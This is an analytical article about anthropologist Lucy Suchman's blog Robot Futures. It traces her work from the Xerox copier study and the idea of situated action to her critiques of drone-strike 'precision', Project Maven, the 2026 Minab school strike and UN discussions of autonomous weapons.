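# Robot Futures: Lucy Suchman's blog on autonomous weapons, robots and AI hype

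## What is Robot Futures, and where do its ideas come from?

Robot Futures is a blog about robotics, artificial intelligence and remotely controlled warfare. The American anthropologist Lucy Suchman, now professor emerita at Lancaster University in England, started it as a New Year's resolution for 2012. In *Anthropological investigations of MIME-NET*, a piece she wrote that year for the blog of the Committee for the Anthropology of Science, Technology, and Computing (CASTAC), she said she wanted to do writing that was "more timely and critical than journal publications allow". She added that journal deadlines and the rest of academic life had already limited her posts.

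She was particularly troubled by the use of armed drones and the arming of ground robots such as the 710 Warrior, a product of iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. She had also started to research what the political theorist James Der Derian calls the military-industrial-media-entertainment network (the "MIME-NET" of her title), in which armed forces, film studios and games companies share people and techniques. Her example was Flatworld, a project in which Hollywood film-makers and games developers helped build simulations of places where American troops were fighting.

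The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of experts that Suchman belongs to, has reprinted two of the posts. In the first, dated 29 June 2012 on ICRAC's *Lucy Suchman* page, she disputes official claims about the precision of drone strikes. In the second, dated 8 April 2018, she criticises a United Nations primer on AI in weapons. ICRAC put that post up the day before government experts met in Geneva to discuss the subject.

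The posts deal with two kinds of weapon that are easily confused. A remotely piloted drone has a crew on the ground that decides what to fire at. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Both are subject to the principle of distinction, the rule in the laws of war that permits attacks on fighters and forbids attacks on civilians.

Suchman came to these subjects from inside the computer industry. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a research intern in 1979, while she was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and stayed until she moved to Lancaster in 2000. She headed PARC's research on work practice and technology for her last eleven years there. She sat on the board of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility from 1982 to 1990, and in April 2016 she served on an expert panel at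 a UN meeting on lethal autonomous weapons.

She has never worked on the military side. In the 2012 piece she described "a concerted effort to avoid any involvement in military worlds", and she recognized that this was awkward, since anthropologists normally learn about a practice by spending time among the people who do it. Instead she had a tour of one laboratory and the Flatworld archive, and she wrote that fieldwork "remains as an aspiration". Her writing about war therefore began with documents, whereas her best-known ideas had come from hours of videotape.

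### The photocopier study

In the early 1980s Xerox sold a large copier with many functions. It advertised the machine with a figure in a scientist's white coat and assured customers that they only had to press the green start button. Customers found it "too complicated", and service managers travelled from Rochester, New York, to ask PARC for help. Suchman writes in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* that she persuaded her colleagues to install one of the copiers at PARC and filmed co-workers trying to use it, who also struggled even though they were scientists and engineers. One tape became the subject of a legend, told in a 2018 *New Statesman* article that Edson (2019) quotes. In that account, Xerox executives scoff at two men who cannot make double-sided copies, until Suchman tells them that both are computer scientists and that one is Allen Newell, a winner of the Turing Award.

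Her colleagues' remedy was an "expert help system" that would coach the user from a screen attached to the copier. According to Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, they reasoned that if people could not understand the machine, engineers could design the machine to understand people. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), the doctoral thesis behind her 1987 book of the same name, describes in detail how the system tried to do this.

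The user first answered questions about the originals and the copies wanted. The program used the answers to fill in a job specification, which determined the plan. The screen then presented the plan as a series of displays, each with a few instructions. The last instruction on a display always called for something the copier could register, such as closing a cover or selecting "Start", and that event brought up the next display. The program started at the final step, checked whether the conditions for that step held, and worked backwards until it found one that did not, so someone repeating a job would not have to go through instructions for things already done.

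All this depended on the assumption that a user who performed the last action on a display had understood and carried out everything above it.

Suchman filmed people using the system for the first time, many of them in pairs. She chose tasks that she had seen give new users trouble and otherwise left them alone. Two people sharing a job have to keep telling each other what they think is going on, so the pairs produced a running commentary without any prompting from her. She then set out the transcripts in four columns:

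| The user: not available to the machine | The user: available to the machine | The machine: available to the user | The machine: design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, pointing, reading aloud, puzzling | Covers opened or closed, paper loaded, selections on the screen | Displays, copies, noises | Why the designer had the program respond in that way |

Nearly everything that helped Suchman understand the users' behaviour was in the first column. The program had access only to the second, which she compared to seeing the user through a keyhole.

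One task was to make two-sided copies of a bound journal. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose sheets, so the users first had to make a loose master copy with a part called the Bound Document Aid. They lifted it open, laid the journal on the glass, and read an instruction to slide the "document cover" over the original. Several pairs couldn't find this cover and shut the whole aid instead. Copying a bound document required the aid to be open, so when the sensors registered that it was closed, the screen returned to the instruction for opening it. This was correct by the program's logic, but the users thought they had done what they were told and took the display for the next step. Some then noticed the repetition ("We did that") and went through the steps again. One pair decided that the copier was supposed to continue by itself, and waited. Another pair got out of the loop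 only because one of them saw the real cover on a later pass.

In another case, the users didn't even have a hint that something was wrong. A pair wanted four copies of a loose document, and the screen displayed an instruction to load all the pages. They loaded only one. The sensors registered paper in the tray, which was all the program needed, so the machine made four copies of page one. One of the users then took that page out and put in page two. Because the job was finished and there was still paper in the tray, the program displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought this described what she had just done, since she had removed the first page to make room for the second. Suchman calls this kind of trouble a "garden path". The mistake satisfied the program's test, and the program's response made sense to the user, so nothing revealed the mistake.

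She also recorded the reverse, a "false alarm". Two users who wanted five copies saw only one come out and wrongly concluded that they had failed. The single copy was the master. The program had registered no fault, so it displayed no remedy, and their question "What do we do then?" went unanswered.

Suchman herself called her method a sort of "uncontrolled experimentation". Because the tasks were chosen for their difficulty, the tapes cannot show how often such breakdowns happen in an ordinary office, but they do show how they happen. The designers used a detectable event, paper in a tray, to stand for the user's intention, which worked until somebody did the same thing for a different reason. A copier with a microphone and a camera could have detected some of what is in the first column, but its designers would still have had to decide what the talk and the pointing meant.

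### Situated action

Suchman's conclusion about copiers rested on a broader one about how people act. Designers and cognitive scientists of the time thought of a plan as something in the head that directs behaviour, so understanding what someone was doing meant working out their plan. Suchman argued that people work out what to do from the situation they are in, and that a plan is one of the resources they use in doing so. She used the term "situated action" to stress that "the course of action depends in essential ways upon the action's circumstances". Plans, in her words, "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan made beforehand has to be vague because nobody can foresee the details, and one used afterwards to explain the action leaves out whatever the person had to improvise.

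She illustrates the idea with a shopping list, an example from the philosopher John Searle. The shopper can consult the list to see what to get next or to check whether the shopping is done. The list specifies how the trip should turn out, but not how to find the beans or choose between two brands.

The thesis opens by comparing a European navigator, who charts a course and keeps to it, with a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who knows which island he wants and steers by wind, waves and stars as conditions change. Suchman argues that the European is improvising too, and that the chart makes this hard to see. She drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to make sense of one another.

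The best-known objection came from Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, in *Situated Action* (1993). They defended the view that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols, by which they meant stored patterns that stand for things. They criticized a group of writers that included Suchman. Several of the claims they attacked belong more to the others, but two of their arguments apply directly to her.

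They argued that fast, unreflective action can be entirely symbolic. A driver rounding a bend does not deliberate, but the eye and brain must still turn a complicated scene into something like "the road curves to the left", which triggers something like "turn to the left". A computer can model this as a rule operating on symbols, and the driver may be following such a rule without being aware of it.

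Vera and Simon also thought Suchman misunderstood plans. In her 1987 book, she imagines a canoeist who studies rapids and plots a route, but once in the water will "effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on skill. They found this "extremely counterintuitive" to anyone who does dangerous things for a living. They argued that an expert's plan includes a rough path and ways of getting back to it after being knocked off, and that a good plan reduces the number of emergencies. Most plans, they said, are strategies for choosing each next action based on current information.

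Suchman answered in the same issue of the journal *Cognitive Science* with a five-page reply, *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). A companion reply by Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, denied that structures in the brain are the same kind of thing as the symbols people write and speak. Suchman's position is perhaps clearest in later remarks in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*. She grants that people make plans, refer to them and find them useful "in all sorts of ways". But a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there", and people have to apply it to the circumstances they meet.

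On this account, the two sides are closer than their quarrel suggests. Vera and Simon seem to be right about the canoeist, who has hardly abandoned a plan that still shapes where the canoe enters the water and where it heads after each mishap. The copier tapes also don't show that symbols cannot represent a situation. But Vera and Simon's remedy would not have fixed the help system, which already followed a strategy in their sense, since it chose every display by checking the current state of the machine. It went wrong because the states it could check were the same whether or not the user had understood. Vera and Simon allow that an internal representation of a real scene will be "highly incomplete" and may be inaccurate. So Suchman's criticism still holds as a question about any automated system, namely which circumstances it can detect and who decided in advance what they would mean.

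### From "are they alike?" to "who makes them alike?"

In 2007 Suchman published a second edition under a new title, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*. She left the old text almost unchanged but added footnotes, a new opening chapter and five new chapters at the end. In the first edition she had stressed how differently people and machines are placed. In the second, she asks when the categories "human" and "machine" become relevant, how people produce likeness or difference between them on a particular occasion, and what follows from it, rather than whether humans and machines are the same or different. With a lifelike robot, this means examining the staging, vocabulary and unseen technicians that make it seem lifelike, an approach she later took to humanoid robots.

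In the introduction, Suchman repeats her earlier claim that user and machine have radically unequal access to an unfolding situation, and that this "profoundly" limits how far they can interact. She added an interest in who draws the line between person and machine, and in the responsibility that comes with drawing it.

The new question came out of fields she had met since the 1980s. Science and technology studies (STS) is the study of how science and technology are made, used and argued over in society. Feminist technoscience is the part of STS concerned with how technologies draw differences between people, and who gains or is harmed. Suchman took the idea of figuration from feminist technoscience, above all from the historian of science Donna Haraway. Figuration is the way images and words give a thing its meaning, as when a company presents a robot as almost human. In *Talk with Machines,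 Redux*, Suchman (2021) argues that figures matter because they affect what people take to be known, what comes to count, and what people ignore. She writes that she has followed the figure of the intelligent, interactive machine since the 1980s with the aim of "slowing down its facile claims".

Suchman herself linked copiers to weapons in the year the blog began. Military writers use "situational awareness" to mean an accurate grasp of one's surroundings, what they mean and what will happen next. In the CASTAC piece, Suchman called the problem of achieving this the "tether" between her earlier research and present-day war. The copier's program inferred the situation from a few sensors and a guess about what the user was trying to do. A soldier at a screen, or a program that selects targets, also has to work out from sensor data what people are doing, and the principle of distinction requires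 telling fighters from civilians.

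## Why does Suchman say that precise weapons can still kill the wrong people?

Suchman wrote *The vagaries of 'precision' in targeted killing*, the 2012 post that ICRAC reprinted, after two events in Washington within days of each other. At the Wilson Center, a policy institute, President Obama's counterterrorism adviser John Brennan said that armed drones had saved American lives and that civilian casualties were "exceedingly rare". At a Drone Summit organized by the activist group CodePink, the Center for Constitutional Rights and the British organization Reprieve, lawyers, journalists and campaigners described many civilian deaths in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia.

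The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had counted over 300 CIA drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2011. The strikes killed between 2,372 and 2,997 people, a range of 625 that gives some idea of how little outsiders could establish. Most of them hit Waziristan, a north-western region that was closed to foreign reporters.

One of the dead was 16-year-old Tariq Aziz. He had joined a project, run by Reprieve and a Pakistani group, the Foundation for Fundamental Rights, in which people in Waziristan documented strikes with their mobile phones. Within 72 hours of his training, a drone struck the car he was travelling in with a younger cousin, killing Aziz. Suchman writes that it remains unknown whether he was the CIA's target or a bystander. The missile hit the car either way, so its precision doesn't show whether the strike was a success or a mistake.

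Suchman argues that Americans supported drone strikes on the promise that they killed only "militants", and she wanted to know how officials decided who was one. Clive Stafford Smith of Reprieve told the summit that the United States routinely offered informants $5,000 to identify "bad guys", which he compared to offering an American $250,000. He also said that targeting relied on the same intelligence that had put people in Guantánamo, where 80% of the detainees had since been cleared. A reward that large gives informants a motive to name someone even if they know nothing, though the Guantánamo figure doesn't measure how often drone strikes kill the wrong people.

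In a signature strike, the attackers don't even know their targets' names. They choose people whose behaviour, usually seen from the air, fits a profile of militancy. Shahzad Akbar, a Pakistani lawyer, called this profiling: "before they used to arrest and question you, now they just kill you." Brennan's speech was about attacks on "individual terrorists". When an audience member asked whether the same standards applied to signature strikes, he said that he had not been speaking of those, but that all American attacks followed the law. The White House had approved signature strikes in Yemen that month.

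Most of the post's evidence comes from opponents of the drone programme, and the post gives no independent count of mistakes. Its strongest point is that the government refused to release its criteria for placing people on kill lists, or the evidence behind them, so nobody outside the government could check Brennan's claim. Suchman's legal standard is more doubtful. She writes that the laws of armed conflict require each target to pose a "concrete, specific and imminent threat to life". In a war, the principle of distinction permits attacks on fighters whether or not they pose an imminent threat; imminence is a test for self-defence outside war. Whether the United States was at war in Pakistan or Yemen was in dispute. Her objection to signature strikes does not depend on the legal standard, since a man who behaves like a fighter may not be one.

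### Hitting a target and choosing one

Suchman gave the fuller argument in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, a paper she was completing at the end of 2019. She argues that official claims about accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits its designated target with whether that target may lawfully be attacked. Improving the weapon does not make the designation more accurate. Brennan confused the two in 2012 when he suggested that no earlier weapon had let Americans "distinguish more effectively between an al-Qa'ida terrorist and innocent civilians", since a missile does not distinguish between people.

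Suchman took the idea of questioning accuracy from Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers came to establish that nuclear missiles would hit their targets. Those missiles were aimed at known military installations, and the difficulty was reaching them from thousands of miles away. When drones are used against people who wear no uniform, the difficulty is choosing the target. She also recalls that critics of the American missile-defence plan of the 1980s distinguished between whether a program meets its specification and whether the specification fits the world. The copier's help system met its specification, but the specification did not fit the world.

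Her figures, again from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, cover 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed by drones in Pakistan, the Bureau identified 190 as children and 534 as civilians. Only 52, or 1.6%, were "high value" targets. The remaining 2,565, more than three-quarters, were classed as "other".

An ordinary fighter can be a lawful target without being important, and some of the people counted as "other" presumably were, so the 1.6% is not a success rate. But the figures do show that, for most of the people killed, the public could not tell whether they were lawful targets, which makes a claim of unprecedented discrimination very hard to believe on trust.

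### Situational awareness

Military doctrine expects the person choosing the target to have situational awareness. The standard definition comes from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, and it requires a person to perceive a situation, comprehend it and project what will happen next. Suchman began to criticize the concept in *Situational Awareness* (2015), which connects the military's concern for keeping "our" bodies safe with efforts to keep distant wars from coming too close to home.

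In the later paper, Suchman objects that the doctrine treats the situation as something that already exists and that more information will reveal. She draws on Karen Barad, a feminist theorist who writes about experiments in quantum physics. Barad uses "apparatus" to mean the whole arrangement, including the observer, through which things become distinguishable from one another. A drone's apparatus in this sense includes the cameras, the radio links, the categories in use and the people watching the screens, all of which help determine who counts as a threat.

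Suchman's main example is a strike in February 2010 in the Uruzgan district of Afghanistan, where US forces killed 23 unarmed Afghans. The *Los Angeles Times* obtained the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations, and several scholars have studied it. The geographer Derek Gregory, whom Suchman quotes, describes a scattered and noisy network of people trying to make a "positive identification" of a threat to American troops nearby. He argues that the video made its viewers feel close to the troops they were protecting, while the Afghans on the screen remained strangers. Lauren Wilcox, a scholar of security, concludes that sharper vision is unlikely to correct such mistakes when viewers already feel that the bodies they see are dangerous. In *Tracking and targeting*, a post on his blog Geographical Imaginations, Gregory quotes a survivor who asked, "How can you not identify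 us?"

Barad's idea can be taken too far here. If the apparatus simply created the difference between fighters and civilians, nobody could call Uruzgan a mistake, and Suchman plainly thinks it was one. The 23 people were unarmed, whatever observers thought they saw. A weaker claim is enough for her argument. Observers' expectations and the categories available to them affect what they conclude from the same picture, so a better picture may only make them more confident.

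She also shows how categories get fitted to what the equipment can measure. In 2013 Letitia Long, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, promoted "activity-based intelligence", in which analysts look for patterns in masses of surveillance data. Long quoted a technologist at the arms company Northrop Grumman who said that where friend and enemy look alike, "it is by their actions that enemies are visible", and that motion is the first sign of activity. Suchman traces how hostile intent is reduced to activity, then to movement, and then to a change between video frames, which a computer can measure. The copier's designers did something similar when they used paper in a tray as a stand-in for what the user wanted.

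### Would better recognition save civilians?

An invented example makes the difference between the two kinds of accuracy easier to see. Suppose that drones watch 1,000 people, of whom 10 are lawful targets. A profile flags 9 of those 10 and also 99 of the other 990. It is right about 90% of each group, which sounds respectable. But it has flagged 108 people in all, and only 9 of them are lawful targets, or 1 in 12. If the military attacks everyone on the list, a missile that never misses kills 108 people, and one that misses half the time kills about 54. The share is about 1 in 12 in both cases. (An accurate missile does spare neighbours and passers-by, which matters a good deal, since Akbar told the summit that shrapnel often killed children in the houses next door.)

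The result is so poor because lawful targets are rare. A small error rate applied to the 990 people who are not lawful targets produces many more names than a high success rate applied to the 10 who are.

Suppose that engineers improve the profile until it wrongly flags only 10 people instead of 99. The list shrinks to 19, about half of them lawful targets, and 89 people who would have died survive. Saving those 89 people is a reason to want better recognition, and it is the best argument against Suchman. The United States made a similar argument in a working paper for the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons. *Unpriming the pump* (Suchman, 2018) describes the paper as promoting these weapons on the grounds that more precise and accurate targeting would reduce unintended civilian casualties. Suchman adds that critics had already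 challenged those promises at length in earlier meetings.

Suchman replies that the example assumes what is in dispute. It treats 10 people as lawful targets, as though someone had a reliable list. In practice, people have to label the data, and different people apply the label "militant" differently. If they count every adult man in a certain place as a militant, software trained on their labels can match those labels perfectly, and the same men will die. The strikes also change who is a militant. The journalist Madiha Tahir told the summit that people in Pakistan joined militant groups mostly over internal divisions, but increasingly because of American attacks.

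This is a good answer for signature strikes. An error rate means little if the people who define the errors also choose the targets and keep their criteria secret. But some people are clearly civilians, such as a child at a desk, even if the line between civilians and militants is disputed. Software that detects signs of a school or a hospital could prevent an attack without deciding who is a militant. Suchman's conclusion about mistaken identification, that "there is no technological solution to this problem", is therefore true of the disputed cases but too strong for the clear ones.

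The humanitarian argument is also weak because it compares the two profiles over the same 1,000 people, while automated recognition makes it possible to watch more people. If the better profile is applied to 10,000 people with the same proportion of lawful targets, it wrongly flags 100, about as many as the worse profile did among 1,000. Suchman comes close to making this point when she warns against treating the speed of automated analysis as a sign that it is valid.

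### Project Maven and the letter to Google

The US Defense Department began Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. According to Suchman's paper, people labelled 150,000 images by hand, using 38 categories of object. Engineers then trained software to draw a box around an object and attach its coordinates. They trained it on the labelled images and on thousands of hours of battlefield video from the Middle East, but had to rework it when conditions in the trial area turned out to be different.

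Suchman wanted to know what the 38 categories were, and what made a vehicle an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase from press coverage of the project. The Department withheld all 5,000 documents about Google's part in the work, so her criticism rests on limited information about what Maven did. The Department's position was that human analysts would still judge what the boxes contained, but a camera that can detect a truck can't detect allegiance to ISIS.

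The software was also not very good at finding trucks. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. These numbers are old and the software has probably improved, but they mean that the humanitarian case in 2018 was a prediction about what the software would be able to do.

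Google's employees learned in early 2018 that the company was working on Maven, and more than 3,100 of them signed a protest. Suchman helped write an open letter supporting them, according to Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018), and told the Institute that she worried most about an increase in "profiling and guilt by association". The letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. The signatories asked Google to end the contract, stay out of military technology, keep personal data away from military operations, and support a ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that the problems with targeted killing "cannot be reduced to the accuracy of image analysis algorithms", and predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to weaken or drop human review.

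According to Suchman, Google said on 1 June 2018 that it would let its Maven contract lapse the following March. A week later it published principles that ruled out supplying AI for weapons. The employees' revolt probably influenced Google more than the professors' letter did, but it did not stop Maven. Defense One (2026) reports that the data company Palantir took over the work, which grew into the Maven Smart System.

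### The Minab school strike

The new system does much more than label video. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also worked out which unit was best placed to strike a target and how. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026.

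One of the places hit that day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor says 156 civilians were killed there, 120 of them children. Iran's own count was at least 168, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026).

Few official findings are available. The Pentagon had still not released its investigation when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission announced in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States was responsible for the strike and that the strike was a war crime. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply.

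The rest of what is known about the causes comes from journalists, whose sources are mostly unnamed. They largely agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images showed that new walls and a separate entrance had been added. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that analysts either missed these changes and public information about the school or failed to enter this information in the targeting database. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three people told CNN that senior officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to recheck old intelligence.

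The accounts differ on AI's role. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed human analysts. By September, reports about the Pentagon's unreleased review, including International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), listed reliance on Palantir's system among the causes, along with old intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, and the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. These accounts could all be true, because software that draws on an outdated database will recommend what is in it, and a person in a hurry may approve the recommendation.

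Minab closely fits Suchman's central distinction. At least one Tomahawk, a guided cruise missile, hit the cluster of buildings, according to an analysis of images and video in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. The *Washington Post* reported that the school was on an American target list. If so, the weapons worked as intended and the error was in the list.

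Her reply to the humanitarian case is weaker here. The mistake was one of fact, and nobody has argued that the pupils belonged to a disputed category. Albergotti's sources thought that a closer look at satellite imagery, or an ordinary internet search, might have prevented it. The military already had software that could compare old and new images, but reviewers normally requested it only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case. Using it on every target would be the kind of technological remedy that Suchman rules out.

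It would be incomplete if CNN's sources are right that people ignored the warnings they had. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time operators had to review each target was "exceedingly small". The Google letter predicted something close to this, but human review seems to have been hurried rather than removed. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error. He added that militaries don't get tools that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

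US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lewis judges any such change by whether somebody checks the results afterwards, and outsiders cannot apply that test while the Pentagon withholds its findings on Minab.

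## Why does Suchman reject the step from smarter machines to autonomous weapons?

If Petraeus is right, a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab. An autonomous weapon would attack without a human decision, so its software would have to do that person's job. *Unpriming the pump*, the 2018 post that ICRAC reprinted, is about whether progress in AI gives any reason to expect software to do this.

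In the post, Suchman closely reads *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a short introduction to AI that the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) wrote for CCW delegates without technical training. It names no authors but thanks Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Suchman inferred that the think tank's views were well represented in it.

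UNIDIR never set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but the part that Suchman disputes goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: AI is advancing rapidly, so machines are becoming more intelligent.

Premise 2: Intelligence is a system's ability to work out the best course of action for achieving its goals.

Premise 3: More intelligent systems can therefore choose well in harder tasks and more complex surroundings.

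Conclusion: People could give these systems more autonomy, meaning more freedom in how they pursue their goals, and the systems would succeed.

UNIDIR stressed that machines don't become autonomous by themselves and that people choose how much freedom to give them. It also distinguished intelligence from autonomy, using the example of a chess grandmaster who knows the best move but can't make it because their hands are tied. It did not conclude that states should build autonomous weapons. Suchman objects to the claim that the systems "would be capable of successfully accomplishing their goals". She calls this a "logical leap" and places it at the crux of the debate on autonomous weapons.

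### What the game of Go leaves out

UNIDIR's main evidence of rapid progress was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go from nothing but the rules. After three days of playing against itself, it beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to none. (Suchman dates its announcement to December 2017, which was when DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaZero. The slip makes no difference to her argument.)

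UNIDIR acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero had no direct military use, and wrote that such methods suit narrow problems with a clear goal, a constrained environment and interactions a computer can simulate. Suchman thinks these conditions should have served as a warning about military uses of AI, but the tone of UNIDIR's passage suggested that the Go results had changed the debate.

Go meets all the conditions. A computer can tell who has won, and the rules determine every legal move. A simulated game is also a real game, so AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million of them and learn from each result. An opponent may play a surprising move but can't change the size of the board. UNIDIR mentions a report that an earlier version played poorly on boards of a different size.

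Unlike a game, combat has no final score for attacking only lawful targets, and often nobody finds out whether the dead were fighters. Enemies hide and use civilian vehicles, while civilians run away or carry guns for reasons of their own. Programmers can simulate combat, but the simulated people will behave only in ways the programmers thought of or had data about.

UNIDIR was more careful than the post suggests. It warned that AI systems are hard to test for war, which is adversarial and full of surprises. It also expected tasks involving judgement or competing values to need people for much longer than driving would. Suchman quotes its admission that AI had problems with predictability and reliability, but she leaves out these two passages, which would have helped her case. Her complaint about emphasis is still fair, because delegates read about Go on the first page and don't reach the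 difficulty of testing for war until the ninth.

She also thinks that UNIDIR understated how much people contribute to machine learning. In supervised learning, people label the examples, as they did for Project Maven. ImageNet, a collection used to train image classifiers, had more than 14 million labelled pictures in 20,000 categories. In unsupervised learning, software finds patterns in unlabelled data, but Suchman points out that people still have to assess what the patterns mean. One of UNIDIR's examples was software that groups financial transactions to help find fraud. Someone has to decide whether an unusual group is fraud or, say, Christmas shopping. If software found that certain men in a district often drove in convoy at night, someone would likewise have to decide whether that made them militants. Targeting therefore still depends on human judgement when a weapon has no operator,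 but people make that judgement earlier, before they have seen the men it will affect.

### Two meanings of "intelligent"

UNIDIR defined AI as the study of "making machines intelligent", which Suchman calls tautological. She prefers to define it as the automation of "aspects of human activity conventionally understood to require intelligence". Her charge isn't quite fair, because UNIDIR's next sentence describes intelligence as the ability to find the best way to achieve one's goals "in a wide range of environments".

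But that explanation creates a worse problem, because AlphaGo Zero was superb at one task in one environment, and so had very little intelligence by UNIDIR's own definition. UNIDIR nevertheless used it as evidence that machines were becoming more intelligent, and inferred that they would therefore cope with complex environments. Skill at one fixed task doesn't show that a machine can handle many different ones. This is probably the best way to understand the "logical leap", since Suchman goes straight on to UNIDIR's concession that all existing AI was "narrow", or limited to a single task or domain.

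The definition also takes the goals for granted. Like the copier's help system, a weapon could meet its specification and still fail, because the specification was wrong.

### Judgement and responsibility

Three years earlier, in *Intervening in the 'rise' of the lethal autonomous weapon* (2015), Suchman explained why she had joined thousands of AI and robotics researchers in signing a July 2015 open letter that called for a ban on autonomous weapons. She wrote that the signatories were worried about software that identifies "particular categories of humans as legitimate targets for killing", a more mundane concern than the *Terminator 3* pictures in news reports about the letter suggested. A category might be everyone in a designated area, or everyone who fits a machine-readable profile.

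Suchman argued that calling this a machine's "decision to kill" is misleading, because "decision" normally implies deliberation. Engineers would replace that deliberation with a specification of what counts as a target. Nobody had shown that such a specification could be unambiguous enough to be reliable, except for some nonhuman targets such as incoming missiles, which have very specific "signatures".

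Suchman's legal standard is too strict, as it was in the 2012 post, because the law also permits attacks on a sleeping soldier or an empty tank. Software can recognize a tank on camera much more easily than it can recognize an intention, so it could in principle carry out more kinds of lawful attack than she acknowledges. It would still have trouble in places like Waziristan, where fighters wear no uniform.

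*Human-Machine Autonomies* (2016), a chapter Suchman wrote with the technology scholar Jutta Weber, treats autonomy as a property of arrangements of people and machines, not of machines alone. A drone that finds its own targets depends on the people who labelled its training images, chose its search area and launched it. Suchman and Weber see this dependence as a reason for concern, although someone who favours such weapons might be reassured that people are always involved. As Suchman summarizes it in the 2015 article, people's capacity to act is now so bound up with technology that there is "an urgent need to reinstate human deliberation" in matters of life and death.

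Their disagreement with the optimist is about when people should deliberate. The designers of an autonomous weapon consider a type of target in advance, while a soldier or drone operator can consider the particular people in view. Suchman's older thesis of situated action is a reason to prefer deliberating on the spot, since it holds that plans are too vague to settle what to do in circumstances nobody foresaw. For instance, a fighter who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and no list covers every way frightened people surrender. Soldiers also receive their rules beforehand, but they can notice when a rule doesn't fit.

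Suchman also supports a ban because the laws of war depend on being able to hold someone responsible. Heather Roff, who helped draft the open letter, told the BBC that a military lawyer checks the targets of American drones, so a human makes the decision and is accountable for it. Roff thought autonomous weapons lacked human control "in any meaningful sense". The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the campaign group Article 36 and became the usual name for requiring that people keep real judgement over the use of force.

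Roff's comparison is awkward for Suchman, because people also controlled the signature strikes she had criticized in 2012. She acknowledges the difficulty only in passing, when she refers to "whatever questions we might have" about how drone targets are chosen.

Her chapter "Il/legal War", in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), extends meaningful human control "from Military Operations to Democratic Governance", in the words of its subtitle. In the case of Minab, control over operations depends on whether the person who approved the strike had enough time and information. Democratic control also depends on whether citizens and their representatives had a say in the decision to go to war and can find out how the military fought it. This wider idea deals better with signature strikes, where a person made the decision but the public could not examine it. But it is much harder to put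 in a weapons treaty, because the CCW restricts particular weapons and many of the governments that would have to agree are not democracies.

### Unclear definitions and tired soldiers

One objection to a ban is that nobody has settled what it would cover. An earlier primer in the same series, UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), acknowledged that every proposed definition addresses some concerns and omits others, so the definition people prefer depends on what worries them. Someone concerned about civilians might want to cover any weapon that picks out people by profile, while someone concerned about accidental wars may care more about the weapon's speed.

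Suchman makes an exception for incoming missiles, but an interceptor that fires at them by itself is an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would include it. A ban only on weapons that select people would be clearer and closer to what worries her, but it would permit a weapon that selects objects with people standing next to them.

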